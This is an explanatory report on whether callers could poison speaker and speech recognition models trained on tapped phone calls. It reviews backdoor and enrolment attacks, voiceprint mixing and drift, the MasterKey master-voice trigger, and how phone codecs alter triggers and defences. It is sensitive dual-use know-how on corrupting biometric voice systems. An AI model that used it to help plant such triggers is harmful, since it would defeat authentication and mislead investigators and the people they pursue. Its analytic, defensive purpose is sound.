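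In their experiments, Ge, Zhang and Sang and their colleagues all altered existing recordings, not live speech. Sang and Liu's program takes 10 to 15 seconds per recording on a powerful graphics card. Zhang and Huang's takes about 70 milliseconds, but it needs the recording first. They also trained on the same fixed section of each recording for which they had computed the noise, whereas a caller doesn't know where an operator will cut up a call.

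Even if the method worked live, it would only make the recordings less useful for training. The operator could still listen to the calls, search them with an existing recogniser and enrol the caller with an existing speaker model.

### How much of the training data is one caller?

Suppose an operator trains a model on 1,000 hours of speech, including two hours by one caller. The caller's share is

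$$\frac{2}{1000}=0.2\%$$

which is close to the 0.17% in the attack by Aghakhani and colleagues. The similarity means little, because their attacker computed every edit for one purpose, whereas the caller supplies two hours of talk. In absolute terms the caller supplies far more audio, 7,200 seconds compared with 25.

The share of one label can be much larger than the share of the whole set. If a keyword has 2,000 training clips and the caller supplied 20 of them, the share of that keyword's clips is

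$$\frac{20}{2000}=1\%$$

If the classifier has ten keywords with 2,000 clips each, the same 20 clips are 1% of one keyword's clips and 0.1% of the training set. Lan and colleagues still had high success rates with computed noise at 10%, and the caller would need 200 clips to reach that share of the keyword's clips. For a nickname with only 50 clips, 20 clips would be 40%.

The caller supplies an even larger share of the speech labeled with their own name. In a speaker identification model's training data, those two hours may be 0.2% of all speech but 100% of the speech under the caller's label. A caller therefore has the most influence over what a model learns about them, some influence over rare words, and almost none over common words or other people's voices.

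None of these experiments used a model trained on intercepted calls with labels from a transcriber, a phone number or another model. We can only infer what a caller could do in each situation, though some of the results help.

### When the labels are correct

A caller might have the same bird singing in the background of every call. Even if the operator labels every call correctly, the model can learn to associate that birdsong with the caller. If 80 of the 100 training recordings with the birdsong belong to the caller, then within the training set the song is good evidence of who is speaking.

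The association can mislead when somebody else has a similar bird, because that person might get a higher score against the caller, as happened with the whistle in the VCTK test. That would give the operator false leads and possibly cause trouble for the other person, but it would also draw attention to the caller's name, which few people trying to avoid surveillance would want.

The caller might also be harder to recognise without the bird. Lan and colleagues found that normal accuracy dropped sharply when nearly all recordings of the target word carried the trigger, because the model had too few clean examples. They tested this only on words, but a speaker model with no clean speech from a caller might have the same problem. The effect is probably weaker if the system enrols people after training, because the operator can enrol the caller from a quiet call.

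Correct transcripts limit keyword attacks in a similar way. If a caller makes a particular sound whenever they say a surname, the model can learn to associate the sound with the surname. The sound alone could then cause false matches, but it would not hide the surname when someone says it.

A caller could hide the name from a small classifier only if the classifier learned to treat the sound as evidence for "other speech", the label for everything that isn't a keyword. The caller's ordinary conversation would correctly receive that label. But this class is usually by far the largest, so the caller's recordings would be a tiny share of it, and other callers would fill it with speech that doesn't contain the sound. With correct labels, false matches on a rare word therefore look more achievable than missed ones, though the caller would still have to supply a substantial share of the recordings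 of that word.

### When the phone number is the label

A shared phone can produce false speaker labels without any attack. If a woman makes 240 calls from her phone and her sister makes 60, a fifth of the recordings under the woman's name are of her sister. Training on these mislabeled recordings probably makes the model worse at telling the sisters apart, and perhaps slightly worse at identifying people who sound like them. In a training set of 100,000 recordings, those 60 calls would be 0.06% of the data, so accuracy for most other speakers would hardly change.

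A caller who deliberately lent out the phone could plant a trigger only if the borrowers' calls shared a sound. The network could fit the labels for one or two borrowers by learning their voices, and would be unlikely to rely on the sound, but with hundreds of borrowers the sound might be the easiest thing to learn. That would resemble the experiment in which Fortier and colleagues added clicks to recordings of 250 people and relabelled them as one target.

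Few private phones have 250 users. A payphone or a prison phone might, but it would be a mistake for an operator to assume that either belongs to one person. The realistic risk is therefore a label that mixes several people's voices, not a backdoor that a stranger could use. Lending out a phone can mislabel training data for a speaker model but not for a speech recogniser, because a phone number doesn't indicate which words a caller used.

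### When a model supplies the label

Pseudo-labels give a caller the most plausible way to cause false transcripts, because the caller's speech influences both the recording and the label.

Keeping only the confident transcripts can raise the share of mistakes in the training data. Suppose callers say an unusual surname 100 times. The recogniser transcribes it correctly 30 times and writes "garden" 70 times. The operator keeps only the transcripts in which the recogniser was confident, which leaves 10 of the correct ones and 60 of the wrong ones. The share of wrong labels has risen from 70% to

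$$\frac{60}{60+10}\approx 86\%$$

and the next recogniser may write "garden" more consistently. (These numbers are invented. A recogniser whose confidence scores reflected its accuracy would lose more wrong transcripts than correct ones.)

A caller might make such mistakes more likely by pronouncing the name oddly. If the operator trained on the transcripts, the mistakes could also affect how the next model transcribes the name when other people say it.

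A caller probably couldn't control the result. The caller can't see the transcripts and doesn't know which mistakes the first recogniser makes with enough confidence to pass the filter. If the first recogniser transcribes the odd pronunciation as "garden" one day and "pardon" the next, the new model has no consistent rule to learn. Correct transcripts from other callers who say the name clearly may also outweigh the wrong ones. And the first recogniser was already missing the name, so the caller would mostly be prolonging an existing weakness.

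Aghakhani and colleagues' recogniser includes a mild version of this loop. During training, an earlier version of the network decides which frames belong to which part of each word, and training continues on those decisions. The attack still worked. But the transcripts came from the dataset, so the experiment doesn't show whether a wrong word would persist from one model to the next.

If the speaker labels come from clustering, a recurring background sound might split a caller's calls into two clusters, as a change of handset can. That could help the caller avoid a match, but the sound would have to outweigh the voice in the first model, which is much harder than being audible.

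### Real cases

None of these studies documents a case in which a caller poisoned a model trained on intercepted calls; their results come from laboratory experiments. The real incidents that Kamel and colleagues describe in their survey's introduction are frauds that used cloned voices or video to take €220,000 from a British energy company in 2019, about $35 million from a bank in the United Arab Emirates in 2020, and $25 million from the engineering firm Arup in 2024. Those attacks deceived people and did not change how a model was trained. Aghakhani and colleagues cite a survey of 28 organisations whose practitioners ranked data poisoning as the most serious threat to machine learning systems, but this ranking shows only that practitioners are concerned about such attacks. A successful attack on an intelligence agency might stay secret, or the agency might mistake it for an ordinary recognition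 error.

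## Could a caller corrupt a voiceprint without any retraining?

A caller has far more influence over their own voiceprint than over any model, because a speaker model learns from thousands of people and a voiceprint may rest on a handful of recordings. In *Defend Data Poisoning Attacks on Voice Authentication*, Li, Baird and Lin (2022) registered voices with Amazon's Alexa, which asked for four spoken commands, and Apple's Siri, which asked for three. They concluded that neither company retrains its network when a new user signs up. If an operator enrols someone from three calls and somebody else is speaking in one of them, a third of the voiceprint is wrong as soon as the operator stores it.

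The damage is limited to that one voiceprint, though, and the operator can undo it by making a new one from better recordings.

A voiceprint may mix two people's voices because the operator enrolled calls from both. It may come from speech that the caller disguised or converted with software. It may also start out correct and drift because the system keeps adding calls it has matched to the same person.

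### Two people in one voiceprint

The arithmetic for a mixture is easiest if every recording of one person gives exactly the same embedding. Let $a$ be the embedding of the voiceprint's owner and $b$ that of a second speaker, both of length 1, with a cosine of 0.1 between them. If a share $p$ of the enrolment speech belongs to the second speaker, the voiceprint is $v=(1-p)a+pb$, and the two people score

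$$s_a=\frac{(1-p)+0.1p}{\lVert v\rVert},\qquad s_b=\frac{p+0.1(1-p)}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

where

$$\lVert v\rVert=\sqrt{(1-p)^2+p^2+0.2\,p(1-p)}$$

At $p=0.3$ the numerators are 0.73 and 0.37 and the length of $v$ is about 0.79, so the owner scores 0.93 and the second speaker scores 0.47. At $p=0.5$ both speakers score 0.74.

With a threshold of 0.5, the voiceprint starts to match a second speaker when they supply about 32% of the enrolment speech. It stops matching the owner only when that share passes about 68%, and in between it matches both people. Lending out a phone is therefore a poor way to hide, because the borrower would have to supply about two thirds of the speech and would start matching long before the owner stopped.

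When two voices are alike, less mixing is enough for one speaker to pass as the other. Suppose two sisters' calls score 0.6 against each other, and a threshold of 0.7 keeps them apart. If a fifth of the speech in the first sister's voiceprint comes from the second, the second scores 0.73 against it and passes, while the first still scores 0.99. An operator could cause this by enrolling everything said on a phone the sisters share.

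Each speaker's share of the voiceprint also depends on how the operator combines recordings. If the software averages one embedding per call, a brother's 20-second call counts as much as the owner's 20-minute one. If it joins the recordings and computes a single embedding, longer calls count for more. For recordings of similar length, the two methods may produce much the same voiceprint. *SLMIA-SR* (2023), a study of whether outsiders can tell whose speech trained a speaker model, found this for several recordings of one person, but it did not join recordings of two people.

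### What real variation changes

Two recordings of one person never give identical embeddings. A simple way to allow for this is to treat each embedding as partly the speaker and partly something peculiar to that call:

$$e=m\,a+\sqrt{1-m^2}\;u$$

Here $u$ has length 1 and is unrelated to either speaker, and $m$ is how strongly the speaker's own voice is present in a call. Averaging many enrolment calls mostly cancels the parts peculiar to each call, but a new call still contains its own, so its expected score is $m$ times the score in the ideal case. The table uses $m=0.7$.

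| Second speaker's share of enrolment speech | Owner's score, identical embeddings | Second speaker's score, identical embeddings | Owner's average score with variation | Second speaker's average score with variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 20% | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| 30% | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| 40% | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
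| 50% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 70% | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.65 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the second speaker's average call now passes only once their share of the voiceprint reaches about 48%, and the owner's average call fails once that share reaches about 52%. This removes most of the range in which both pass. In general, a half-and-half voiceprint gives both people about 74% of the owner's usual score. The second speaker starts to match before the owner stops matching only if the threshold is below that level. With a higher threshold, the owner's calls start to fail first, and around an even mixture the average call by either person fails.

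Individual calls scatter around these averages. At a share of 20% or 30%, some of the owner's lowest-scoring calls will drop below the threshold, while a few of the second speaker's highest-scoring calls may already pass. A brother who borrows the phone would probably score higher than the table suggests, because his embedding would share whatever the handset adds to the owner's.

A model's threshold can be close to the owner's usual score. Li, Ze and colleagues (2023), in *Enrollment-stage Backdoor Attacks on Speaker Recognition Systems via Adversarial Ultrasound*, played people's own recordings through a loudspeaker and scored them on four models. The average scores ranged from 0.692 to 0.770, and the models' thresholds on the same dataset ranged from 0.636 to 0.724. With gaps this small, the calculation above predicts that an even mixture would match neither person. But that calculation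 assumes a cosine of 0.1 between strangers, which may be too low for these models. If the two people scored 0.5 against each other, each would score about 87% of the owner's usual score against the mixture.

### Enrolment attacks in the laboratory

Li, Baird and Lin tested the half-and-half case directly. In their scenario, an attacker intercepts a new customer's connection to a voice login service and replaces five of the customer's ten enrolment recordings with the attacker's own. The service then accepted the attacker's voice in 88.0% to 99.7% of attempts, across two speaker models and two datasets. They paired attackers and victims at random, so the attack did not depend on finding a similar voice.

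They also tried the attack on models they had poisoned during training, by labelling the attacker's recordings as belonging to 5% or 10% of the training speakers. The extra poisoning made surprisingly little difference, so the attack's success came almost entirely from the enrolment recordings. Success rates ranged from 79.5% to 99.5%, and in one case the extra poisoning lowered the rate by nine percentage points.

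Kamel and colleagues object that the experiment used far more enrolment recordings than real systems do, and that it assumed access an attacker would rarely have. Both objections are weaker for tapped calls. An operator who enrols people from existing recordings, as ICE wants to do, could use dozens of calls. A shared phone puts the second voice under the owner's name without any interception. But few people lend out their phone for half their calls, and the experiment used audiobook readings and celebrity recordings, not phone calls.

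Li, Ze and colleagues polluted a voiceprint during enrolment by mixing in a computed sound instead of a second person's voice. Their attacker plays ultrasound near the victim during enrolment. People cannot hear it, but the microphone distorts it, which leaves lower-frequency sound in the recording. The attacker computes that sound beforehand from a few secret recordings of the victim, so that the polluted voiceprint is close to both the victim's voice and the sound by itself. Afterwards the attacker plays the sound alone and passes as the victim.

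When the researchers added the sound digitally, speaker verifiers using ECAPA-TDNN accepted it 95.6% of the time, and those using Pyannote, another speaker model, accepted it 98.9% of the time. They still accepted the victim at least 97.1% of the time. With a clean voiceprint, Pyannote never accepted the sound in verification. When the researchers played the ultrasound in three rooms of different sizes, with the victim's speech coming from a nearby loudspeaker, the attack succeeded at least 91.7% of the time.

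More genuine speech weakened the attack. When the victim's recordings lasted six seconds and the sound only 3.5, success fell to 81%, which Li, Ze and colleagues attribute to the averaging in the pooling step. A four-second sound would make up only 0.7% of a ten-minute call, so it would have to continue or recur through much of the call to have a similar effect. Success also depended on the model. A sound computed on ECAPA-TDNN worked at least 97% of the time on four other models, but only 71% on SpeakerNet and 41% on the much larger WavLM-Xvec.

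If a caller managed this on their own line, a friend who played the same sound on another phone might match the caller's voiceprint and send the operator after the wrong person. The caller would remain just as easy to find, because the method is designed to keep the owner's voice matching. The researchers also computed their sounds using scores from a system they could query, and a tapped caller cannot query the operator's system.

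### How software lets the wrong voice in

The wrong voice can enter a voiceprint without an attacker if the recording has both ends of the call on one track and diarisation fails to separate the speakers. *Benchmarking Diarization Models* (Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues, 2025) tested five current systems on 196.6 hours of audio in several languages. The best had an error rate of 11.2%, and an open-source competitor had 13.3%. The error rate is the total time during which the software misses speech, reports speech that isn't there or chooses the wrong speaker, divided by the total speaking time.

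Missed speech was the largest cause of error, but it is fairly harmless here because it only reduces the material for enrolment. Confusion between speakers was the second largest, especially in recordings with many people. Even if the whole 11.2% were the wrong person's voice, spread evenly over the calls, the owner would score 0.99 in the ideal calculation and the other person would score 0.22.

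The average error rate for diarisation is a poor guide to the quality of any particular voiceprint, because the errors may be concentrated in a few calls. Suppose the software separates the speakers perfectly in 90 of 100 two-person calls and merges them into one group in the other ten. If both people talk equally, the wrong speaker accounts for only 5% of the speaking time across all the calls. But an operator who enrolled someone from one of those ten calls would store a voiceprint made half from the other person's speech.

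Separating the speakers in a recording, known as diarisation, is still worth doing. Snyder, Garcia-Romero and colleagues (2019), in *Speaker Recognition for Multi-Speaker Conversations Using X-Vectors*, found that it substantially reduced recognition errors when a recording contained several people. Testing a mixed call against a voiceprint is easier than enrolling a target from one, because the software can score every voice it finds and keep the best result. For enrolment, it has to decide which voice belongs to the target, and an error there affects every later comparison.

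One way to decide is to look for a voice that recurs across calls. *The NIST SRE summed channel speaker recognition system* (Sun and Ma, 2014) describes a system that separates the speakers in several mixed-track phone calls and then searches for the person common to all of them. Enrolling from three such calls gave an equal error rate of 7.82%, or 4.19% on the English tests. Current models would probably do better. But if a man uses a line only to call his wife, both voices recur in every call, and even a better model could not identify the phone's owner from the recordings alone. A caller who handed the phone to the same friend during every call would create a similar problem.

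### Disguised and converted voices

A caller whose voice is the only one in the recording can also distort it. The most obvious way is to disguise it while the operator collects enrolment calls and speak normally afterwards. Li, Ze and colleagues note that pitch changes noticeably worsen speaker recognition and that earlier researchers have used them to disguise voices. If the disguised and ordinary voices have a cosine similarity of 0.4, a voiceprint built only from disguised speech will miss the caller's ordinary speech at a threshold of 0.5.

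The plan requires a lot of discipline. When the mixture calculation is applied to one person's ordinary and disguised voices, the ordinary voice scores 0.51 if just one enrolment call in eight is undisguised. If half are undisguised, both voices score 0.84. Occasional disguise would then help the operator by producing a voiceprint that matches the caller with or without the disguise. These figures again assume identical embeddings within each voice, so a real system might need more than one ordinary call in eight to reach the same score. A caller who spoke normally during enrolment and disguised their voice later might also avoid a match, but this would be evasion, since it wouldn't corrupt the voiceprint.

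Making a voiceprint resemble a specific person is harder, at least without software. Kamel and colleagues describe an early experiment in which professional impersonators raised the false-accept rate of older speaker verifiers from 9.03% to only 11.61%. In another, attackers who spoke through plastic pipes to alter their voices' resonances passed as their targets 60% of the time. The attacker's natural pitch had to be close to the target's. Both experiments tested impersonation on a finished system. Enrolling those voices instead might produce a voiceprint that also matches the person imitated, but the results do not show how often this would happen.

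Voice cloning removes most of the need for skill at mimicry. Li, Baird and Lin replaced half the enrolment recordings of 5% of their accounts with clones of the victims' voices. Recognition accuracy stayed at about 95% for both genuine and cloned speech, so the model treated each clone as much the same speaker as the victim. A caller who used such software in every call could presumably lead the operator to store another person's voice under the caller's name. The software would have to work live and sound natural to the person on the other end, who might notice that a relative's voice had changed.

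### Voiceprints that update themselves

Voices change with age and illness, and people buy new phones, so an operator may update a voiceprint by averaging in newly matched calls. The match threshold then also determines which calls enter the average, which normally keeps strangers out. But if the voiceprint already includes another speaker's voice, that speaker's calls can pass the threshold and corrupt it further.

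Suppose a voiceprint is the average of two calls by the phone's owner and one by his brother, and the cosine between the two men's voice embeddings is 0.1. The brother scores 0.52 against that average, which passes a threshold of 0.5, so the system adds his next call. After four more calls by the brother and none by the owner, the owner scores 0.45 and no longer matches his own voiceprint. If both men kept calling, each man's share of the average would settle near his share of the calls. An update rule that relies on the phone number alone would accept the brother from the start.

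A caller might also move a correct voiceprint gradually. At a threshold of 0.5, the system accepts a call whose embedding is up to 60 degrees from the voiceprint. If a caller could always speak at the edge of acceptance and always change their voice in the same direction, three accepted calls would stop a one-call voiceprint from matching their original voice. A voiceprint that averages twenty calls would take about 34. These are the minimums for a plain average, and nobody could control their voice that precisely without seeing the scores. Drift would be easier if the operator kept only the latest calls, because the older ones would drop out of the average.

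The best experimental evidence for this kind of drift comes from face recognition. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) describes an attack on systems that add newly accepted images to a user's stored template, the facial equivalent of a voiceprint. The attacker starts with one photo of the user and computes a series of faces between the user's and the attacker's. The system accepts the first because it is close to the user's face, and adding it shifts the template enough for the system to accept the next. Eventually the system accepts the attacker's unaltered face, and the user can still log in.

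When the attacker knew which network the system used, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time with fewer than ten added images. When the network was unknown, which is much closer to a caller's position, success fell to around 15%. A detector based on the steady direction of the changes caught over 99% of attacks after two images, though it could confuse them with some legitimate changes in appearance.

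Lovisotto and colleagues designed their attack to avoid rejected images, since a phone may demand a PIN after several failures. A tapped caller faces no lockouts, but also can't tell whether a call has been accepted. The researchers' program could compute each intermediate face, while a caller would have to find intermediate voices by ear, and a voice that sounds halfway between two people may not be halfway between their embeddings.

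Updating can also repair a voiceprint. Li, Ze and colleagues expect regular updates to weaken their own attack, because each new recording of the victim's voice pulls the average back towards it. The same should happen after a brother gets his own phone, as long as the owner's voice still scores high enough for the system to add his calls.

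## What does a phone line do to a planted trigger?

A model can learn a caller's trigger only if the trigger survives the phone line. Most of the experiments described so far did not test this, because the researchers put edited files straight into the training set. A phone and its network cut off some frequencies, approximate other sounds and may drop the background noise between words. An ultrasonic tone will not get through, but a whistle or a change of voice mostly should.

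### From the microphone to the archive

The microphone can weaken a trigger, since a phone held to the mouth picks up the voice far better than a faint sound across the room. It can also create sound that was not in the air. Two ultrasonic tones can make a microphone produce a third tone at the difference between their frequencies, and the phone line can carry that tone if it falls within the speech range. Li, Ze and colleagues relied on distortion of this kind when they polluted voiceprints with ultrasound. A single steady tone, such as the 21 kHz one Koffas and colleagues used to plant a backdoor, does not produce audible sound this way.

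The phone may then try to remove background noise. Suppression software usually turns down frequencies that stay much the same while the speaker pauses, so a steady hum or tone is more likely to be reduced than a whistle. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that publishes telephone standards, also describes detectors that classify each hundredth of a second of sound as active or inactive. One of its standards lets the sending phone save capacity during inactive periods, which the receiving end fills with artificial "comfort noise". The operator may therefore record only hiss if a bird sings between a caller's sentences, but some of the song probably gets through if it sings while the caller is talking.

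Next, the equipment samples the sound, which means measuring it at regular intervals. ITU's *Pulse Code Modulation (PCM) of Voice Frequencies* (1988), the standard usually known as G.711, recommends 8,000 samples per second with eight bits for each. As GlobalSpec's *Computer Telephony Encyclopedia* explains, G.711 can therefore encode only frequencies up to 4 kHz, half the sampling rate. A higher tone gives exactly the same samples as some lower one. At sample number $n$, a tone of frequency $8000-f$ has the value

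$$\cos\!\left(2\pi\frac{(8000-f)\,n}{8000}\right)=\cos\!\left(2\pi n-2\pi\frac{f n}{8000}\right)=\cos\!\left(2\pi\frac{f n}{8000}\right)$$

so nobody could tell a 5 kHz tone from a 3 kHz tone in the samples. (The same holds if 8,000 is replaced by any multiple of it, so a 21 kHz tone would also turn into a 3 kHz one.) To prevent these false tones, telephone equipment filters out the high frequencies before sampling. ITU specifies that order for G.729, another common standard. With the filter in place, an 8 kHz recording contains nothing above 4 kHz and no trace of an ultrasonic tone.

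A speech codec then compresses the samples. G.711 barely compresses them, using 64,000 bits per second, or eight per sample. G.729 uses 8,000 bits per second, or one per sample, by modelling how people produce speech. It describes the sound as a source, roughly the buzz or hiss from the throat, shaped by a filter, roughly the mouth. It searches a numbered codebook for the source signal that best reproduces the original, then sends that signal's number and the filter settings. Voices come through well, but a click or a doorbell fits the model less well, so the receiver gets the nearest sound the codec can build.

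Some codecs send even less of the original waveform. The mobile codec EVS represents certain frequency ranges by parameters instead of matching their waveform, according to *General description of the coder*, iTecSpec's copy of the EVS specification. That could erase Xiong and colleagues' delay filter, which depended on the timing of the sound waves. A trigger based on pitch or speaking rate should be more likely to survive.

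Mobile and Wi-Fi calls can also lose packets of data. *Enhanced Voice Services (EVS)*, a page from Fraunhofer IIS, a German institute that develops audio codecs, says that the EVS codec conceals such gaps to limit the damage. Several phone codecs work in frames of 20 milliseconds. The clicks that Fortier and colleagues used lasted about a fifth of a second, so each would span about ten frames. If a network lost one frame in a hundred at random, about 90% of the clicks would arrive whole, and most of the others would lose a tenth of their length. Packet loss is therefore a minor obstacle on a decent connection, except for triggers that last only a few hundredths of a second.

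Finally, the operator stores the call. The ITU has a standard for compressing G.711 recordings without loss, but an operator with a huge archive may prefer to compress them again with some loss. If the operator stores everything at 8,000 samples per second, calls that arrived at a higher sampling rate lose everything above 4 kHz.

### Narrowband, wideband and internet calls

Callers often cannot tell how much of their voice the line carries. Fraunhofer IIS puts the upper limit at 3.4 kHz (narrowband) for most calls and around 7 kHz (wideband) for the "HD Voice" services on some networks. The narrowband version of AMR, a mobile phone codec, keeps the bandwidth of traditional telephony, according to *Adaptive Multirate Wide Band*, from the mobile operators' association GSMA. Newer codecs go higher. The equipment maker Nokia lists EVS as covering everything from narrowband to the full range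 of hearing. For internet calls, *RTP Payload Format for the Opus Speech and Audio Codec* (Spittka, 2015) gives five bandwidths for the Opus codec, which can switch between them.

| Codec | Typical use | Frequencies it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| G.711 | Landlines and some internet calls | Up to 4 kHz, but in practice about 300–3400 Hz |
| AMR narrowband | Mobile calls | About 300–3400 Hz |
| G.722 | Higher-quality speech services | 50–7000 Hz |
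| AMR wideband | Mobile "HD Voice" | Up to about 7 kHz |
| EVS | Newer mobile networks | Narrowband to fullband, depending on the call |
| Opus | Internet calls | Up to 4, 6, 8, 12 or 20 kHz |

A call made through a web browser can still end up with telephone bandwidth, because *WebRTC Audio Codec and Processing Requirements* (Valin and Bran, 2016) requires compliant software to support G.711 as well as Opus. Even the widest setting of Opus stops at 20 kHz, just below the tone that Koffas and colleagues used.

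Wideband calls carry more of the frequencies a trigger can use. Narrowband calls drop sound above 3.4 kHz, including the sharp edge of a click and much of the hiss in an "s". They affect pitch less. A man's voice may have a pitch of 120 Hz, well below the 300 Hz at which the telephone band begins, but it also contains overtones at 360 Hz, 480 Hz and so on, and their 120 Hz spacing still reveals the pitch. The emotional triggers of Schoof and colleagues could therefore survive a narrowband line, at least in part.

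### A master voice played down the line

The best evidence from a real phone line comes from Guo and colleagues' MasterKey, an attack on companies that verify customers by voice. The attacker publishes a poisoned speech dataset, or a model trained on one, and waits for a company to use it. The attacker then phones the company, claims to be a customer and plays a three-second recording that is supposed to match anybody's voiceprint. The attacker has no recordings of the customers and doesn't know which model the company runs.

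Zhai and colleagues found that adding the same tone to everyone's recordings usually failed, so they gave each cluster of voices its own tone. Guo and colleagues wanted a single trigger and looked at why one was hard to train. They found the same conflict as Zhao and colleagues: training pulls the trigger's embedding towards those of many people while pushing those people's embeddings apart. Copies of the trigger also shift each person's average embedding towards it, which makes ordinary recognition worse.

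Their answer was to begin with a voice that is already as close as possible to everybody. Let $c_1,\dots,c_K$ be the average embeddings of $K$ speakers. The attacker looks for the embedding

$$e_p=\arg\min_e\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert e-c_k\rVert$$

which has the smallest average distance to all of them. (If the formula squared the distances, the answer would be exactly the average of the $c_k$. Without the square it is another central point, usually nearby.) Training then has to move this trigger less far in any direction than it would a tone, which starts out well away from human voices.

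The attacker cannot use the company's model to compute the $c_k$, so they use a surrogate, as Aghakhani and colleagues did. A speech generator then turns $e_p$ into a spoken sentence. Attacks with five sentences succeeded 98.4% to 100% of the time on one type of model. A model poisoned with one sentence also gave high scores to other sentences, so it had evidently learned the voice rather than the words.

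A model that has learned a clean trigger may not recognise it after it has passed through a phone line. Let $u$ be the trigger and $D(u)$ the version that reaches the other end. Guo and colleagues poisoned the training data with an estimate of $D(u)$, written $\tilde D(u)$, which they made by adding noise to the trigger, removing frequencies outside the telephone band and storing the result more coarsely. During the attack they played the clean $u$, which the real line turned into $D(u)$. Their simulation of a phone call is fairly crude because it leaves out speech codecs and packet loss.

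### What the master voice achieved

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned six existing speaker models on poisoned data, producing 53 versions that differed in the loss function, the amount of poison, the share of speakers affected or the trigger sentence. They tested each version on 310 enrolled speakers whose voices they had kept out of training. An attack counted as successful if the trigger scored above 0.75 against the speaker's voiceprint. In the main test, they added poison equal to 15% of each training speaker's audio.

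| Model | Equal error rate, unpoisoned | Trigger accepted, unpoisoned | Equal error rate, poisoned | Trigger accepted, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Vector | 4.75% | 0% | 5.67% | 100% |
| Vgg-M | 9.37% | 52.2% | 8.46% | 87.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 6.37% | 4.68% | 8.7% | 78.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 7.83% | 0% | 6.8% | 72.4% |
| AERT | 11.3% | 0% | 7.5% | 77.8% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 5.56% | 64.1% | 9.63% | 79.6% |

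With a second loss function, success ranged from 70.7% to 100%, but the equal error rates were higher, at 9.1% to 16.6%.

Two unpoisoned models accepted the trigger more than half the time, so the attack's success rates can't be attributed entirely to poisoning. On ECAPA-TDNN, poisoning raised the success rate by only 7 or 16 percentage points, depending on the loss function. Most of the trigger's success there came from a voice that the model confused with other people's even without poisoning.

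The same problem affects the results at lower poison rates. The abstract says that success remained around 50% at a 3% poison rate, and the paper reports over 40% for three of four models at 1%. One of the three was Vgg-M, whose success rate varied between 43% and 87.5% across poison rates. Since the unpoisoned Vgg-M already accepted the trigger 52.2% of the time, its lowest figure is not evidence of a backdoor. The results for ResNet-50 and AERT are more convincing. These models accepted the trigger 4.68% and 0% of the time without poison, and about 40% of the time at a 1% poison rate. On D-Vector, success fell from 100% at a 15% poison rate to zero at rates below 9%.

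The fixed threshold of 0.75 is a more serious worry. In another test, Guo and colleagues enrolled all 921 LibriSpeech speakers in one model and poisoned it with data based on up to 500 TIMIT speakers. With 100 speakers in the poisoned set, the trigger matched 201 of the 921 people. With 400 or 500, it matched all 921, and with 500 its average similarity to them was 0.92.

Nothing can be that close to everybody unless everybody is close together. The trigger's average similarity to $n$ voiceprints, $c$, cannot exceed the length of their average $\bar v$. If $\rho$ is again the average similarity between two different people, the formula for the clusters of Zhai and colleagues gives

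$$c^2\le\lVert\bar v\rVert^2=\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}\quad\Rightarrow\quad\rho\ \ge\ \frac{nc^2-1}{n-1}$$

For $n=921$ and $c=0.92$, $\rho$ is at least 0.85. Since no pair can score above 1, at least 38% of all pairs of different people must score above 0.75, and the true share is probably much higher. An operator who used that threshold would get very many false matches between strangers, with or without a trigger.

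This calculation is not in the paper, and it covers only the test with 921 people. The models in the table could have the same problem despite their low equal error rates, because each rate is measured at whatever threshold suits that model. A poisoned model might separate people quite well at a threshold of 0.95 and hardly at all at 0.75. To show that the trigger does better than a stranger's voice, the researchers would have to report how often ordinary strangers passed at 0.75, but they give only equal error rates.

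### The trials through air and by phone

Guo and colleagues first played the trigger from a loudspeaker to a smartphone between 0.2 and 1 metre away. The success rate was mostly above 80% on four poisoned models and hardly changed with distance.

For the phone trial, the researchers called one phone from another, played the trigger into the calling phone and tested the models on the audio that arrived at the other end. A trigger prepared without the channel simulation did noticeably worse by phone than as a file, but the call made little difference to one prepared with it. The paper first reports consistent success of 80% on all six models, then, a paragraph later, an average of over 60% across the six. The lower figure may include some of the weaker tests, but the paper doesn't explain the difference, so "above 60%" is the safer reading.

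The researchers don't report which codec the calls used, how many calls they made or how much the results varied between calls. They also don't report playing the trigger by phone to the unpoisoned models, two of which might well have accepted it. The trial is still good evidence that a synthetic voice can keep enough of its character over a phone network for a speaker model to respond to it, but it is weaker evidence of how often a backdoor would work over the phone.

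The training data is again the obstacle for a tapped caller. The attacker had put the trigger under the names of hundreds of speakers, and the attack on D-Vector failed completely when fewer than 75% of the training speakers had it. Attacks on other models worked with a smaller share. A caller who spoke in the master voice on every call would put it under only one name, which would mainly show the operator what that caller sounds like.

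### Finding the master voice in a training set

Activation clustering, a common way to look for poisoned recordings, sorts recordings into groups, as Fortier and colleagues tried with a transcriber. When Guo and colleagues tried it on the tones used by Zhai and colleagues, it found every poisoned recording because the tones form a group of their own. MasterKey's master voice sits among ordinary voices, so clustering found only 28% of the MasterKey recordings when they made up 15% of the data, and 8% when they made up 2%.

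The trigger can also be detected because its embedding lies close to the average of the training set. Guo and colleagues computed that average and removed every recording whose embedding was too close to it. The embeddings of real people's voices lie in all directions around the average, and few are near it. In a test with 2,500 genuine recordings by 50 speakers and 50 copies of the trigger, the method removed all 50 copies and no genuine recordings. The embeddings came from an unpoisoned model, so an operator would need one to use this method.

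That is a small test on clean speech. A short or noisy intercepted call may carry so little of the speaker's voice that its embedding also ends up near the average, and the method would then throw away a genuine call. The method is also designed for one kind of attack. A click or a whistle on one person's recordings would leave their embeddings near that person's other calls, far from the centre.

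### When the poison also arrives by phone

Guo and colleagues had to simulate the phone line's distortion because they supplied the poison as files but delivered the trigger by phone. On a tapped line, both arrive by phone. If a caller makes the same sound $u$ on every call, the operator's training set contains the distorted versions $D_1(u),D_2(u),\dots$ that the line delivered, and a later call delivers another. The model can learn the distorted sound directly, so nobody needs to predict the distortion.

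This is an inference, because none of the experiments described here poisoned a model with real phone calls. It suggests that some laboratory results underestimate how well triggers work over phone lines, such as the erratic results Krčo and colleagues got when they applied a telephone filter only in testing. A model still cannot learn any part of a trigger that the line removes, because that sound never reaches the recording.

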